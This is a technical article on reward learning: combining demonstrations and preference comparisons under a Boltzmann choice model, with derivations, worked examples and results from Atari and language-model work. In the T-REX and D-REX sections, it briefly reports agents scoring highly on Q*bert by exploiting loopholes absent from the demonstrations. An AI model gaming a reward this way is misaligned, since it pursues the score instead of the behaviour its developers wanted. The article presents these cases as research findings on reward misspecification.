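# Combining demonstrations and preference comparisons in a single reward learning objective

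## Demonstrations, comparisons and reward models

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a scoring function for behaviour from human data, then train a system to behave in ways that score well. Engineers use it when they can't write the scoring function by hand. For example, nobody knows a good formula for computing, from a robot's sensors, how well it has scrambled an egg. Most of the human data consists of demonstrations or comparisons. A demonstration is an example of the desired behaviour, such as a recorded game or a written answer. A comparison is a judgment that one of two behaviours is better than the other. Either form can train a system alone, and since the late 2010s researchers have tried various ways to use both.

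### A game and a summariser

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games while hiding the game's score from them. At each step the agent receives an observation (what is on the screen) and takes an action. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and a trajectory is the full record of observations and actions in one episode. Human experts supplied demonstrations by playing. An annotator then compared pairs of clips of the agent's play, each 25 steps or about 1.7 seconds long, and marked the better one. In most runs the annotator was a program with access to the hidden score, which made it practical to run many experiments. The team used these judgments to train a reward model, a neural network that takes in the screen and returns a number. They trained the policy to collect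 as much of this predicted reward as it could. The method extended *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), which used comparisons alone.

The same vocabulary applies to language models, where the policy is the distribution over responses to a prompt. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treats the text so far as the observation, the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, and the finished response as the trajectory. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied reward learning to summaries of Reddit posts. Their demonstrations were the short summaries that the posters themselves had written for some 123,000 posts. They also released almost 65,000 comparisons, in which paid labelers chose the better of two summaries of the same post.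 The reward model took a post and a summary and returned a single number for the whole summary, whereas the Atari reward model had scored every moment of play.

### Both kinds of data as choices

To learn a reward from human behaviour, one needs an assumption about how reward and behaviour are connected. People make mistakes, so the assumption has to leave room for noise. The usual one is the Boltzmann choice model. A person who faces a set of options $C$ picks option $c$ with probability

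$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random. As $\beta$ grows, the person picks the highest-reward option almost every time.

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) used this one formula to describe demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections of a robot's arm, spoken instructions and even switching a robot off. They named this common interpretation "reward-rational choice". To apply it, a modeller has to specify the options the person chose from and how each option maps onto a trajectory. For demonstrations and comparisons, the options are already trajectories, so the mapping is trivial and only the option set differs.

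A demonstrator, on this reading, chose from the set $\Xi$ of all possible behaviours. Writing $\beta_D$ for the demonstrator's rationality coefficient, the probability of the demonstration $\xi_D$ is

$$P(\xi_D \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta_D\, r(\xi_D))}{\sum_{\xi \in \Xi} \exp(\beta_D\, r(\xi))}.$$

A rater chose from two. With coefficient $\beta_C$,

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2 \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta_C\, r(\xi_1))}{\exp(\beta_C\, r(\xi_1)) + \exp(\beta_C\, r(\xi_2))} = \sigma\big(\beta_C\,[r(\xi_1) - r(\xi_2)]\big),$$

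where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This two-option case is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons.

Suppose a post had only three possible summaries, with rewards 2, 1 and 0, and both coefficients equal 1. A demonstrator then writes the best summary with probability $e^2/(e^2+e+1)$, about 0.67. A rater who sees the best and the middle one prefers the best with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73. Both probabilities follow from the same reward function, so either kind of data can serve as evidence about it. With real text, the sum in the demonstrator's formula, known as the normaliser, has more terms than any computer could list, and methods differ considerably in how they deal with this.

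The reading has weak points. Demonstrators are never shown the full set of options $\Xi$, so the modeller has to guess it, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse inferred reward. For example, a perfect run may not have been an option for a clumsy player. A rater's options are explicit, but the noise model can be wrong. The plain formula sends the error rate to zero as one clip becomes far better than the other, but people still make mistakes in such cases, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Pooling raters can also produce a cycle of preferences that no reward function can reproduce. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three people each rank three answers consistently, but as a group prefer the first to the second, the second to the third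 and the third to the first, each time by two to one.

Researchers still build on the formalism, sometimes loosely. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, used it to train reward models on six kinds of simulated feedback. They paired each demonstration with a stretch of random behaviour and labelled the demonstration as preferred. This treats the demonstration as a choice between two behaviours instead of a choice among all possible behaviours, so they did not compute the sum over all behaviours.

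### Fitting a policy or a reward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the policy directly on demonstrations, without first learning a reward. It adjusts the language model $\pi$ to maximise the sum of $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over prompts $x$ and demonstrated responses $y$, which means predicting each token of a demonstration from the tokens before it. In robotics the same procedure is called behaviour cloning. Sun shows that it is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence between the demonstrators' distribution and the model's, which is large when the model gives almost no probability to something demonstrators often write. The model therefore learns to give probability to everything in the data, including careless answers. Stiennon and colleagues also object that the likelihood does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym.

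Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the same demonstrations and infers a reward under which they are good choices. In the Boltzmann version, one looks for the $r$ that maximises the logarithm of the demonstrator's formula,

$$\beta_D\, r(\xi_D) - \log \sum_{\xi \in \Xi} \exp(\beta_D\, r(\xi)).$$

The left-hand term raises the score of what the person did, while the other lowers the scores of the alternatives, especially those that the current reward makes likely. A policy can then train on the learned reward. This is an indirect method if the aim is only to imitate. Zeng and colleagues justify it by arguing that a cloned policy has no guidance once it drifts into situations absent from the demonstrations, so its errors compound, while a reward still ranks the available actions there. That ranking helps only to the extent that the inferred reward is right about those situations.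 They also cite recent work in which cloning continued to perform well over long tasks, which makes the general case for IRL look weaker than it once did.

Comparisons call for a Bradley-Terry reward model. For each pair, let $y_w$ be the response that the rater preferred and $y_l$ the other. Training minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

with $\beta_C$ set to 1. Each step moves the two scores apart, strongly if the model currently has the pair in the wrong order and hardly at all if it already separates them well. For game clips, $r$ is the sum of the predicted rewards over the clip. Christiano and colleagues liken the outcome to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

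### The three-stage pipeline

Language-model developers usually chain SFT, a Bradley-Terry reward model and reinforcement learning. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this sequence to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and began with SFT on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. For a separate set of 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine model responses each, and the team fitted a reward model to all the pairs that those rankings imply. Finally a reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, trained the policy on prompts with no human labels at all, to maximise the average of

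$$r(x, y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The subtracted term penalizes the policy for drifting from the SFT model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. (Most papers also write this weight as $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the $\beta$ that describes how noisily people choose.) Stiennon and colleagues, who had earlier used the same penalty for summaries, say that it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

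Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they also preferred it to the SFT model. In the summarisation work, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that went through all the stages beat the posters' own summaries in 61% of judgments, against 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. These results are good evidence that comparisons add something to demonstrations. The InstructGPT results don't show whether demonstrations add anything to comparisons, because Ouyang and colleagues had no baseline that learned from comparisons without first learning from demonstrations.

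The pipeline therefore uses both sources, but the demonstrations shape its reward model only indirectly. The reward model starts from the SFT model's weights, and most of the responses that labelers ranked came from SFT models. Ouyang and colleagues also shifted the finished reward model's scores so that the demonstrations averaged zero. The loss has no term that rewards the model for scoring a demonstration highly. The summarisation project is a partial exception, since labelers' comparisons included the posters' summaries. Even there, a demonstration counted as good only when a labeler preferred it, and judging by that 61%, labelers often didn't.

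Later simplifications kept this division. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) merged the reward-model and reinforcement-learning stages into one loss on the policy, but that loss still uses only comparisons. In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues still described the three stages as the standard process, and asked why it should be. Demonstrations, like comparisons, have a likelihood under a reward function, so the reward could be learned from both datasets in a single stage.

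### The reward's free constant and its scale

Fitting one reward to two sources requires knowing which features of the reward the choice model does not determine. Adding 10 to all three rewards in the summary example multiplies the numerator and denominator of each formula by $e^{10}$, so the probabilities stay at 0.67 and 0.73. For language models, the shift can even differ from prompt to prompt, because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function of the prompt to the reward changes neither the preferences nor the best policy under the drift penalty. A score of 3 therefore means nothing on its own, and scores can't be compared across prompts.

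Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't affect a comparison between two clips of equal length, because the constant cancels. It does affect reinforcement learning in games where some episodes last longer than others, since a positive constant rewards the agent for staying alive. Designers therefore have to choose the zero point, and both Atari teams did so by normalising predicted rewards to a mean of zero.

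The scale of the reward is tied to $\beta$, because the two enter the choice model only as a product. Doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves every choice probability unchanged. Setting $\beta$ to 1 therefore amounts to choosing a unit of reward, such that the better option wins about 73% of the time when the gap is one unit. Once $\beta$ is known, the rater's errors become informative. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that a Boltzmann rater's error rates reveal how far apart two rewards are, while a rater who never errs reveals only their order. The scale also matters in later training. Ibarz and colleagues called the scale of their reward model arbitrary, but their reinforcement learning was very sensitive to it, so they fixed the standard deviation at 0.05, a value they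 found by trial. Learning from both demonstrations and comparisons involves two coefficients, $\beta_D$ and $\beta_C$. Choosing a unit can set one of them to 1, but setting the other then requires a substantive assumption about how reliable demonstrators are relative to raters.

A team with data like InstructGPT's, 13,000 prompts with demonstrations and 33,000 with rankings, faces several design choices that the standard pipeline fixes by default. The first is whether demonstrations should inform the reward model or only the policy. If they inform the reward model, the loss can treat each one as a choice from all possible responses or as the preferred response in an artificial pair. The team also has to decide how much weight to give a demonstration relative to a comparison, and whether to train the reward model on demonstrations and then comparisons, or on both throughout. Finally, it has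 to choose what to evaluate the combined model against, given that the raters who would judge it may not agree with the people who wrote the demonstrations.

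## What each kind of data can and cannot tell a reward learner

A team that already has several thousand comparisons could spend its money on demonstrations or on more comparisons. Which would improve its reward model more depends mainly on which behaviours the existing data includes and how skilled the demonstrators are.

### Coverage

Raters usually compare behaviours that the policy produced. If a language model gives a certain kind of excellent answer once in 10,000 attempts, such an answer will appear about twice in 10,000 comparisons of two sampled responses each. The reward model then gets almost no evidence about how good that kind of answer is, however careful the raters are. Similarly, if an agent in a game never leaves the first room, raters have no clips of the second room to compare.

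Researchers call this a problem of coverage. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, say that a distribution of training responses $\mu$ covers a policy $\pi$ with constant $C$ if

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \le C$$

for every prompt $x$ and response $y$. A policy that gave the excellent answer half the time would have a ratio of 5,000 to the model above. They prove that DPO, which trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons, is only guaranteed to find the best policy if the data covers every possible policy. Reinforcement learning on a reward model needs less. The drift penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, so the data only has to cover policies in that neighbourhood (and even there $C$ can be large, since it can grow exponentially with the allowed drift). This solution has a price: if the best behaviour lies outside that neighbourhood,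 the policy won't find it.

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy improves. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse this for a simplified policy and raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If all the pairs come from the starting policy, then in the worst case reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, whatever the learning method, where $C$ grows exponentially with the distance between the starting policy and the target. If each batch comes from the latest policy, about $C \log(1/\varepsilon)$ are enough, so going from an error of 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the number of comparisons instead of multiplying it by a hundred. But the first batch still needs about $C$ comparisons, because a rater has to see a good answer before preferring it. Demonstrations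 can avoid much of this sampling because they supply good answers that the policy doesn't yet have to produce.

A reward model trained on a fixed dataset still assigns rewards to behaviour outside it, but those rewards depend on how the network generalises, and no human has checked them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), an overview of the theory, says that good responses missing from a fixed dataset have no gradient signal. That holds for a model that scores each response separately. A neural network shares its weights across responses, and Song and colleagues show that DPO can then raise the probability of excellent responses that appear nowhere in the data. Without such sharing, DPO can raise the probability of bad ones.

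Demonstrations contain no information about near misses. In *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) show that, for a finite list of responses, the best-fitting reward gives each response a probability equal to its share of the demonstrations. If there is only one demonstrated summary, every other summary gets probability zero, including one that is gibberish and one that is identical except for a wrong date. A real network will separate these two, probably by scoring the summary with the wrong date almost as high as the original because the texts look alike. But the wrong date may be exactly the error the developers wanted the reward model to catch. Li and colleagues raise the same worry about safety, where the reward has to locate the boundary between permissible and impermissible actions. A rater can supply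 the missing information by comparing the demonstrated summary with its near miss.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

Learning from demonstrations is also limited by the demonstrator's skill. Supervised fine-tuning copies the demonstrator's mistakes, although the learner can do slightly better than the demonstrator if those mistakes are random enough to average out. IRL can avoid this limit if it infers the right reward, since a capable agent could pursue that reward better than the person did. But if a novice loses the ball early in Breakout and IRL infers a reward that makes this game near-optimal, it has inferred the wrong reward.

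Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. The method fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to pairs of demonstrations taken from a ranking. The model only has to score the better demonstration in each pair higher, so it doesn't have to rate any of them as good. If the learned reward depends on features that can keep increasing, such as bricks broken or distance covered, a policy trained on it can outperform the best demonstration.

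For each of eight Atari games, the team recorded 12 games by a reinforcement-learning agent at successive points early in its training and ranked them by true score, which gives 66 comparisons. They masked the score display, and for most of the games they cut the recordings into 6,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 observations long. They fitted the reward model to these pairs, then trained a new policy on it for 50 million frames. The policy beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and the policy averaged 221. In Hero, the policy scored zero, against 13,235 for the best demonstration.

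These numbers are the best of three training runs, and the demonstrations were very weak. On Seaquest, T-REX scored 747 against a best demonstration of 600, but the best human demonstration that Ibarz and colleagues used scored 101,120. On Breakout, T-REX did beat their human expert, who scored 79. A high score also doesn't prove that the learned reward matches the true one. On Q*bert the two correlated poorly, yet the policy reached 32,346 points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appears in none of the demonstrations.

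T-REX tolerates some bad labels. Brown and colleagues replaced the true rankings with majority votes from crowdworkers, which matched the true order for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. The policy still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, but it scored almost nothing on Enduro, which had the least accurate labels. When trained on recordings of novice human players, T-REX beat the best player in three of five games. It failed on Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, which, like Hero, involve navigating a maze while pursuing several objectives.

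*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, a successor to T-REX that generates the rankings without asking anybody. It clones a policy from the demonstrations, then replaces some fraction of the clone's actions with random ones. It ranks recordings with more noise as worse and runs T-REX on the resulting ranking. The experiments used ten demonstrations for each of seven Atari games, with five noise levels between 2% and 100% and 20 recordings per level. For two simulated robots, a single demonstration was enough. The final policy beat the best demonstration in every task except Pong. The average gain over the best demonstration in the Atari games was 39%, excluding Q*bert, where the policy exploited a known loophole. On the Hopper robot, an imitation method called GAIL scored 2,700, ahead of both D-REX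 at 2,072 and the best demonstration at 1,168. This suggests that imitation without rankings is less strictly capped than the argument above implies.

D-REX assumes that more noise means worse behaviour. The team checked this on all nine tasks and it nearly always held, but the assumption only ranks behaviour by noise level and doesn't specify how fast performance falls. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) instead estimated the relation between noise and performance from the recordings, and beat D-REX by 87.5% on average over three robotics tasks.

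Extrapolation in general needs stronger assumptions. The D-REX paper also contains a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator. Write $J(\pi \mid R^*)$ for the total discounted reward that a policy collects under the true reward $R^*$, and $J(\mathcal{D} \mid R^*)$ for the demonstrations' average. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the learned policy is certain to do better than this average if

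$$J(\pi^* \mid R^*) - J(\mathcal{D} \mid R^*) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left-hand side is the demonstrator's shortfall from the best policy $\pi^*$. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how differently the learned policy and $\pi^*$ behave, and $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 in even a single state requires a shortfall of more than 2. The condition gets much harder to meet as the demonstrator improves, which is consistent with the T-REX results. The largest error may also be in a state that no demonstration reached, so the coverage problem applies here too. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and checking it requires knowing the true reward, so I'd treat it more as an explanation of what can go wrong than as a test.

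### How much one answer is worth

A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information. It reaches that limit only when the learner considers both answers equally likely and the rater makes no errors. Rankings carry more per question, but less than one bit for each pair they imply. A ranking of nine responses implies 36 pairs, but there are only $9!$ possible orders, so it carries at most 18.5 bits. By the same calculation, the 66 pairs in each T-REX game carried at most 29 bits.

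The one bit from a comparison can still rule out many possible rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a preference for one trajectory over another restricts the weights to one side of a plane. Brown and colleagues prove in the D-REX paper that a random cut of this kind halves the remaining volume of possible rewards on average, so seven cuts eliminate about 99% of it. This helps less when there are many features. Halving the uncertainty in each of 100 weights requires shrinking the volume by a factor of $2^{100}$, which takes at least 100 comparisons.

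A demonstration can carry far more information than a comparison. With four possible actions at each of 1,000 steps, there are $4^{1000}$ possible recordings, so one recording can carry up to 2,000 bits. In the thesis *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) describes this difference as a central drawback of comparisons, because the learner sees one choice between trajectories instead of a person's action at every step.

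However, much of the information in a demonstration is about the demonstrator rather than the reward. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, describe comparisons as "more accurate but less informative than demonstrations". People often steer a robot arm with a controller that has fewer degrees of freedom than the arm, so the recording reflects the controller's limits as well as the person's mistakes. Even a flawless demonstration can show behaviour the person doesn't want from the robot. Palan and colleagues cite a finding that people don't want a self-driving car to drive as aggressively as they do. In a comparison, the rater judges the robot's behaviour directly and needs no skill at the controls.

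Demonstrations and preference judgments fail in different ways, so a few judgments can sometimes supply information that a large set of demonstrations lacks. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) learn from many demonstrators whose skill is unrecorded. They train a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each action, and use the differences between demonstrators to sort actions into two groups. The unlabelled recordings don't show which group is good, so they ask an expert about a few actions, although one query is enough in principle. In simulated control tasks where only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's actions were good, the resulting policy did about as well as policies trained on the good actions alone.

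### What unlimited data would leave open

No amount of data can settle some questions about the reward. Skalse and colleagues identified these questions by grouping all the rewards that would produce the same data. Two ways of changing a reward are especially important here. The first, potential shaping, assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to every state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Along a trajectory, the additions cancel except at the two ends, so the best policy stays the same. The second moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average fixed. For instance, an action with two equally likely outcomes might be worth 1 in both cases, or 2 in one and 0 in the other.

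Demonstrations can't rule out either change, even if the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model exactly. If the demonstrator is always optimal, even more rewards fit. Comparisons by a Boltzmann rater rule out both changes, provided raters compare fragments of every length from everywhere in the environment. Adding comparisons to demonstrations therefore narrows down the reward, which matters when the environment changes. Suppose that after deployment the first outcome in the example happens 90% of the time. The action is then worth 1 under one reward and 1.8 under the other, even though the demonstrations fit both equally well.

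Demonstrations add less to comparisons than comparisons add to demonstrations. Under these assumptions, Boltzmann comparisons already determine everything about the reward that demonstrations in the same environment would. Demonstrations do help if the raters never err, because their comparisons then reveal only a ranking. For example, if a safe move earns 4 points and a gamble earns 10 or 0 with equal probability, raters who see finished games will prefer 10 to 4 and 4 to 0, which doesn't settle whether to gamble. An expert demonstrator who takes the gamble does settle it. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if each source distinguishes some rewards that the other can't, combining them leaves less ambiguity about the reward than either alone. They add that within one fixed environment, most sources seem to leave similar ambiguities.

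For language models, demonstrations and comparisons can provide nearly the same information about the reward. If thousands of people each summarised the post whose three possible summaries have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the summaries would appear with frequencies of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The logarithms of those frequencies are about one unit apart, just like the rewards, and thousands of comparisons would give the same differences. In practice a post has one demonstration, so these frequencies can't be estimated, and raters see only the responses that some policy happened to write. The reasons to combine the sources are these gaps in the data and the fact that real people don't follow the Boltzmann model, and the theorems assume neither problem exists.

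### Which source to add

For a team deciding how to spend its next hours of human time, these arguments suggest the following.

| Situation | Source that adds most | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hard exploration | Demonstrations | Raters can't compare good behaviour that the policy never produces. Ibarz and colleagues found demonstrations most useful in Atari games of this kind. |
| Weak demonstrator | Comparisons, including rankings of the demonstrations | Imitation reproduces the weakness, while a ranking shows which direction is better. |
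| Policy already near expert level | New comparisons of the policy's own outputs | The policy already covers most of what an expert would show, and a reward model that recognises expert work may still rank the policy's outputs badly. |
| Few raters | Demonstrations, if the demonstrators are skilled | Each comparison yields at most one bit, so it makes sense to save the raters for near misses that demonstrations leave unresolved. |

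## Writing one likelihood for both kinds of data

The Boltzmann choice model gives a probability for each demonstration and each comparison, so a team with both kinds of data can search for the single reward that makes all of it most probable.

### The objective and its gradients

Let $r_\theta$ be a reward model with adjustable parameters $\theta$. There are $N_D$ demonstrations $\xi_i$ and $N_C$ comparisons, and in comparison $j$ the rater preferred $\xi_j^+$ to $\xi_j^-$. Jeon and colleagues assume that the choices are independent once the reward is fixed, so their probabilities multiply. The logarithm of the product is

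$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N_D} \big[\beta_D\, r_\theta(\xi_i) - \log Z_\theta\big] + \sum_{j=1}^{N_C} \log \sigma\big(\beta_C\,[r_\theta(\xi_j^+) - r_\theta(\xi_j^-)]\big),$$

where $Z_\theta = \sum_{\xi \in \Xi} \exp(\beta_D\, r_\theta(\xi))$ is the normaliser. For a language model, each prompt has its own normaliser. Every demonstration and every comparison counts once here, which amounts to a source weight $w$ of 1.

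Independence is a strong assumption. If the same contractors write the answers and judge the pairs, and they all like long answers, both datasets contain the same bias. The objective then treats one bias as two separate pieces of evidence.

To maximise $\mathcal{L}$ by gradient ascent, one needs the derivative of each part. Differentiating $\log Z_\theta$ gives $\beta_D$ times an average of $\nabla r_\theta$, in which each behaviour counts in proportion to its Boltzmann probability. One demonstration therefore contributes

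$$\beta_D \Big[\nabla r_\theta(\xi_i) - \sum_{\xi \in \Xi} P(\xi \mid r_\theta)\, \nabla r_\theta(\xi)\Big].$$

As in ordinary IRL, a step in this direction raises the demonstration's reward and lowers the rewards of the alternatives, here in proportion to their current probabilities. A policy that follows the Boltzmann model produces behaviours with these probabilities, so in practice the learner can lower the reward on the policy's samples. The increases and decreases cancel, on average, once the reward model can no longer distinguish the samples from the demonstrations.

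Writing $p_j$ for the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice, one comparison contributes

$$\beta_C\,(1 - p_j)\,\big[\nabla r_\theta(\xi_j^+) - \nabla r_\theta(\xi_j^-)\big].$$

The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the reward of the rater's choice is proportional to $1 - p_j$, where $p_j$ is the probability the model gave that choice. The gradient is therefore eight times as large when $p_j$ is 0.2 as when it is 0.9.

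The two formulas are the same rule applied to different option sets. With two options, subtracting the probability-weighted average leaves $1 - p_j$ times the difference between them.

### Three responses, worked through

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and both rationality coefficients equal 1. Of ten people who each write a response, six write A, three write B and one writes C. Ten raters then compare B with C, and eight prefer B.

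With the demonstrations alone, the best-fitting probabilities equal the observed shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the reward gap between B and C is $\ln(0.3/0.1) = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$. With the comparisons alone, the best fit has $\sigma(b - c) = 0.8$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the rewards of A, B and C. The gap is then $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, and the reward of A is undetermined.

The joint objective is

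$$6a + 3b + c - 10 \log(e^a + e^b + e^c) + 8 \log \sigma(b - c) + 2 \log \sigma(c - b).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives $6 - 10\,p_A = 0$, so $p_A = 0.6$. The comparisons never involved A, so they don't affect its probability. Let $s = \sigma(b-c)$ be the chance that a rater prefers B to C. The derivative with respect to $b$ gives

$$(3 - 10\,p_B) + (8 - 10\,s) = 0.$$

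The Boltzmann model also implies $s = p_B/(p_B + p_C)$. Since $p_B + p_C = 0.4$, we have $s = 2.5\,p_B$, and the equation becomes $35\,p_B = 11$. So $p_B = 11/35$ and $p_C = 3/35$.

| Data used | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Gap A–B | Gap B–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| Comparisons | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined | 1.39 |
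| Both | 0.600 | 0.314 | 0.086 | 0.65 | 1.30 |

A quicker way to derive the last gap, $\ln(11/3)$, is to split writing a response into two choices: whether to write A and, if not, whether to write B or C. Four demonstrators reached the second choice and split 3 to 1. Adding the raters' 8 to 2 gives 11 to 3. A demonstration of B or C therefore counts exactly as much as one comparison between them, and the joint gap is closer to the raters' gap because there were ten raters and only four of these demonstrators.

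At the joint optimum, the reward fits neither dataset perfectly. The demonstrations still push the reward of B down, with a gradient of $3 - 10 \times 0.314 = -0.14$, and the comparisons push it up by the same amount. The comparisons also narrowed the reward gap between A and B from 0.69 to 0.65, although no rater saw A. A's probability is fixed at 0.6, so any extra probability for B must come from C, which brings B's reward closer to A's.

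### Four treatments of the normaliser

The calculation was easy because $Z$ had three terms. Zeng and colleagues mention that the language model Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{255}$ different 50-token responses, too many to sum over. The comparison half of the objective avoids this problem because the rater chooses between two options. For demonstrations, early IRL methods computed the sum exactly with dynamic programming, which requires a small environment with known rules. Larger problems need one of the following approaches.

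#### Ignoring it

DemPref, a method for robots by Palan and colleagues, leaves out the normaliser $Z$, and so does its successor in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020). Both methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(\xi) = \omega \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, where the weight vector $\omega$ has length at most 1. They score each candidate $\omega$ by $\exp(\beta_D\, \omega \cdot \Phi(\xi_D))$ and then multiply by the comparison likelihoods. This is an approximation, because $Z$ depends on $\omega$. Without $Z$, the logarithm of the demonstration term is linear in $\omega$ and could grow without bound if the length of $\omega$ were not limited.

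If each response in the example has its own weight, the weights that best fit the demonstrations alone are in the proportions 6 : 3 : 1, or 0.88, 0.44 and 0.15 when scaled to length 1. These weights rank the responses correctly, but the B–C gap of 0.29 comes mostly from the limit on length. Ten times as many demonstrations in the same proportions would give the same gap.

Dropping the normaliser also removes the comparison between the demonstration and the alternatives, so only the raw feature values matter. Suppose every feasible drive has a speed between 20 and 30 metres per second, and the demonstrator drives at 20. The full likelihood implies that the demonstrator dislikes speed, but the shortened one implies that they like it, because 20 is positive. Engineers can mostly fix this by subtracting from each feature its average over the feasible trajectories. $\log Z$ is then nearly constant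 when $\beta_D$ is small, so dropping it loses little. No such fix works for an ordinary neural network, because it could raise the reward of every trajectory at once.

#### Estimating it with samples from the policy

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated the normaliser from $M$ trajectories $\xi_m$ produced by a policy $q$:

$$\hat{Z} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\exp(\beta_D\, r_\theta(\xi_m))}{q(\xi_m)}.$$

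Dividing by $q(\xi_m)$ corrects for the policy producing some trajectories more often than others. The team shows that without this correction the estimate doesn't converge to the right value, and the method fails to recover good rewards. The estimate is most accurate when $q$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta_D\, r_\theta)$, which is the policy that best trades off reward against randomness. Since the reward keeps changing, the method alternates between improving the reward on all the samples so far and improving the policy on the latest reward. With this method, a PR2 robot learned from human demonstrations to place a dish gently in a rack.

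The estimate can be very noisy if the policy rarely produces the behaviours with the highest reward. If the policy in the example picks among A, B and C with equal probability, there is a 1.7% chance that ten samples include no A. In that case A's reward doesn't appear in $\hat{Z}$, and the learner can raise it without limit or penalty. With $10^{255}$ possible responses, the samples will almost never include the demonstrated one. Finn, Levine and Abbeel had this problem with small batches, where the objective frequently became unbounded. They solved it by adding the demonstrations to the samples, so that raising a demonstration's reward also raises $\hat{Z}$. This required them to estimate how probable the demonstrations were, which they did by fitting a Gaussian distribution to them.

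Language-model versions train the policy with the usual penalty $\lambda$ for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, often the SFT model. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, prove that maximising the demonstration likelihood is then equivalent to

$$\max_\theta \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r_\theta(x, y) - r_\theta(x, y')}{\lambda}\right] + \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

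where $y$ is a demonstration and $y'$ a sample from $\pi$. The normaliser has disappeared because the inner minimisation computes it. At the minimum, the policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r_\theta(x,y)/\lambda)$.

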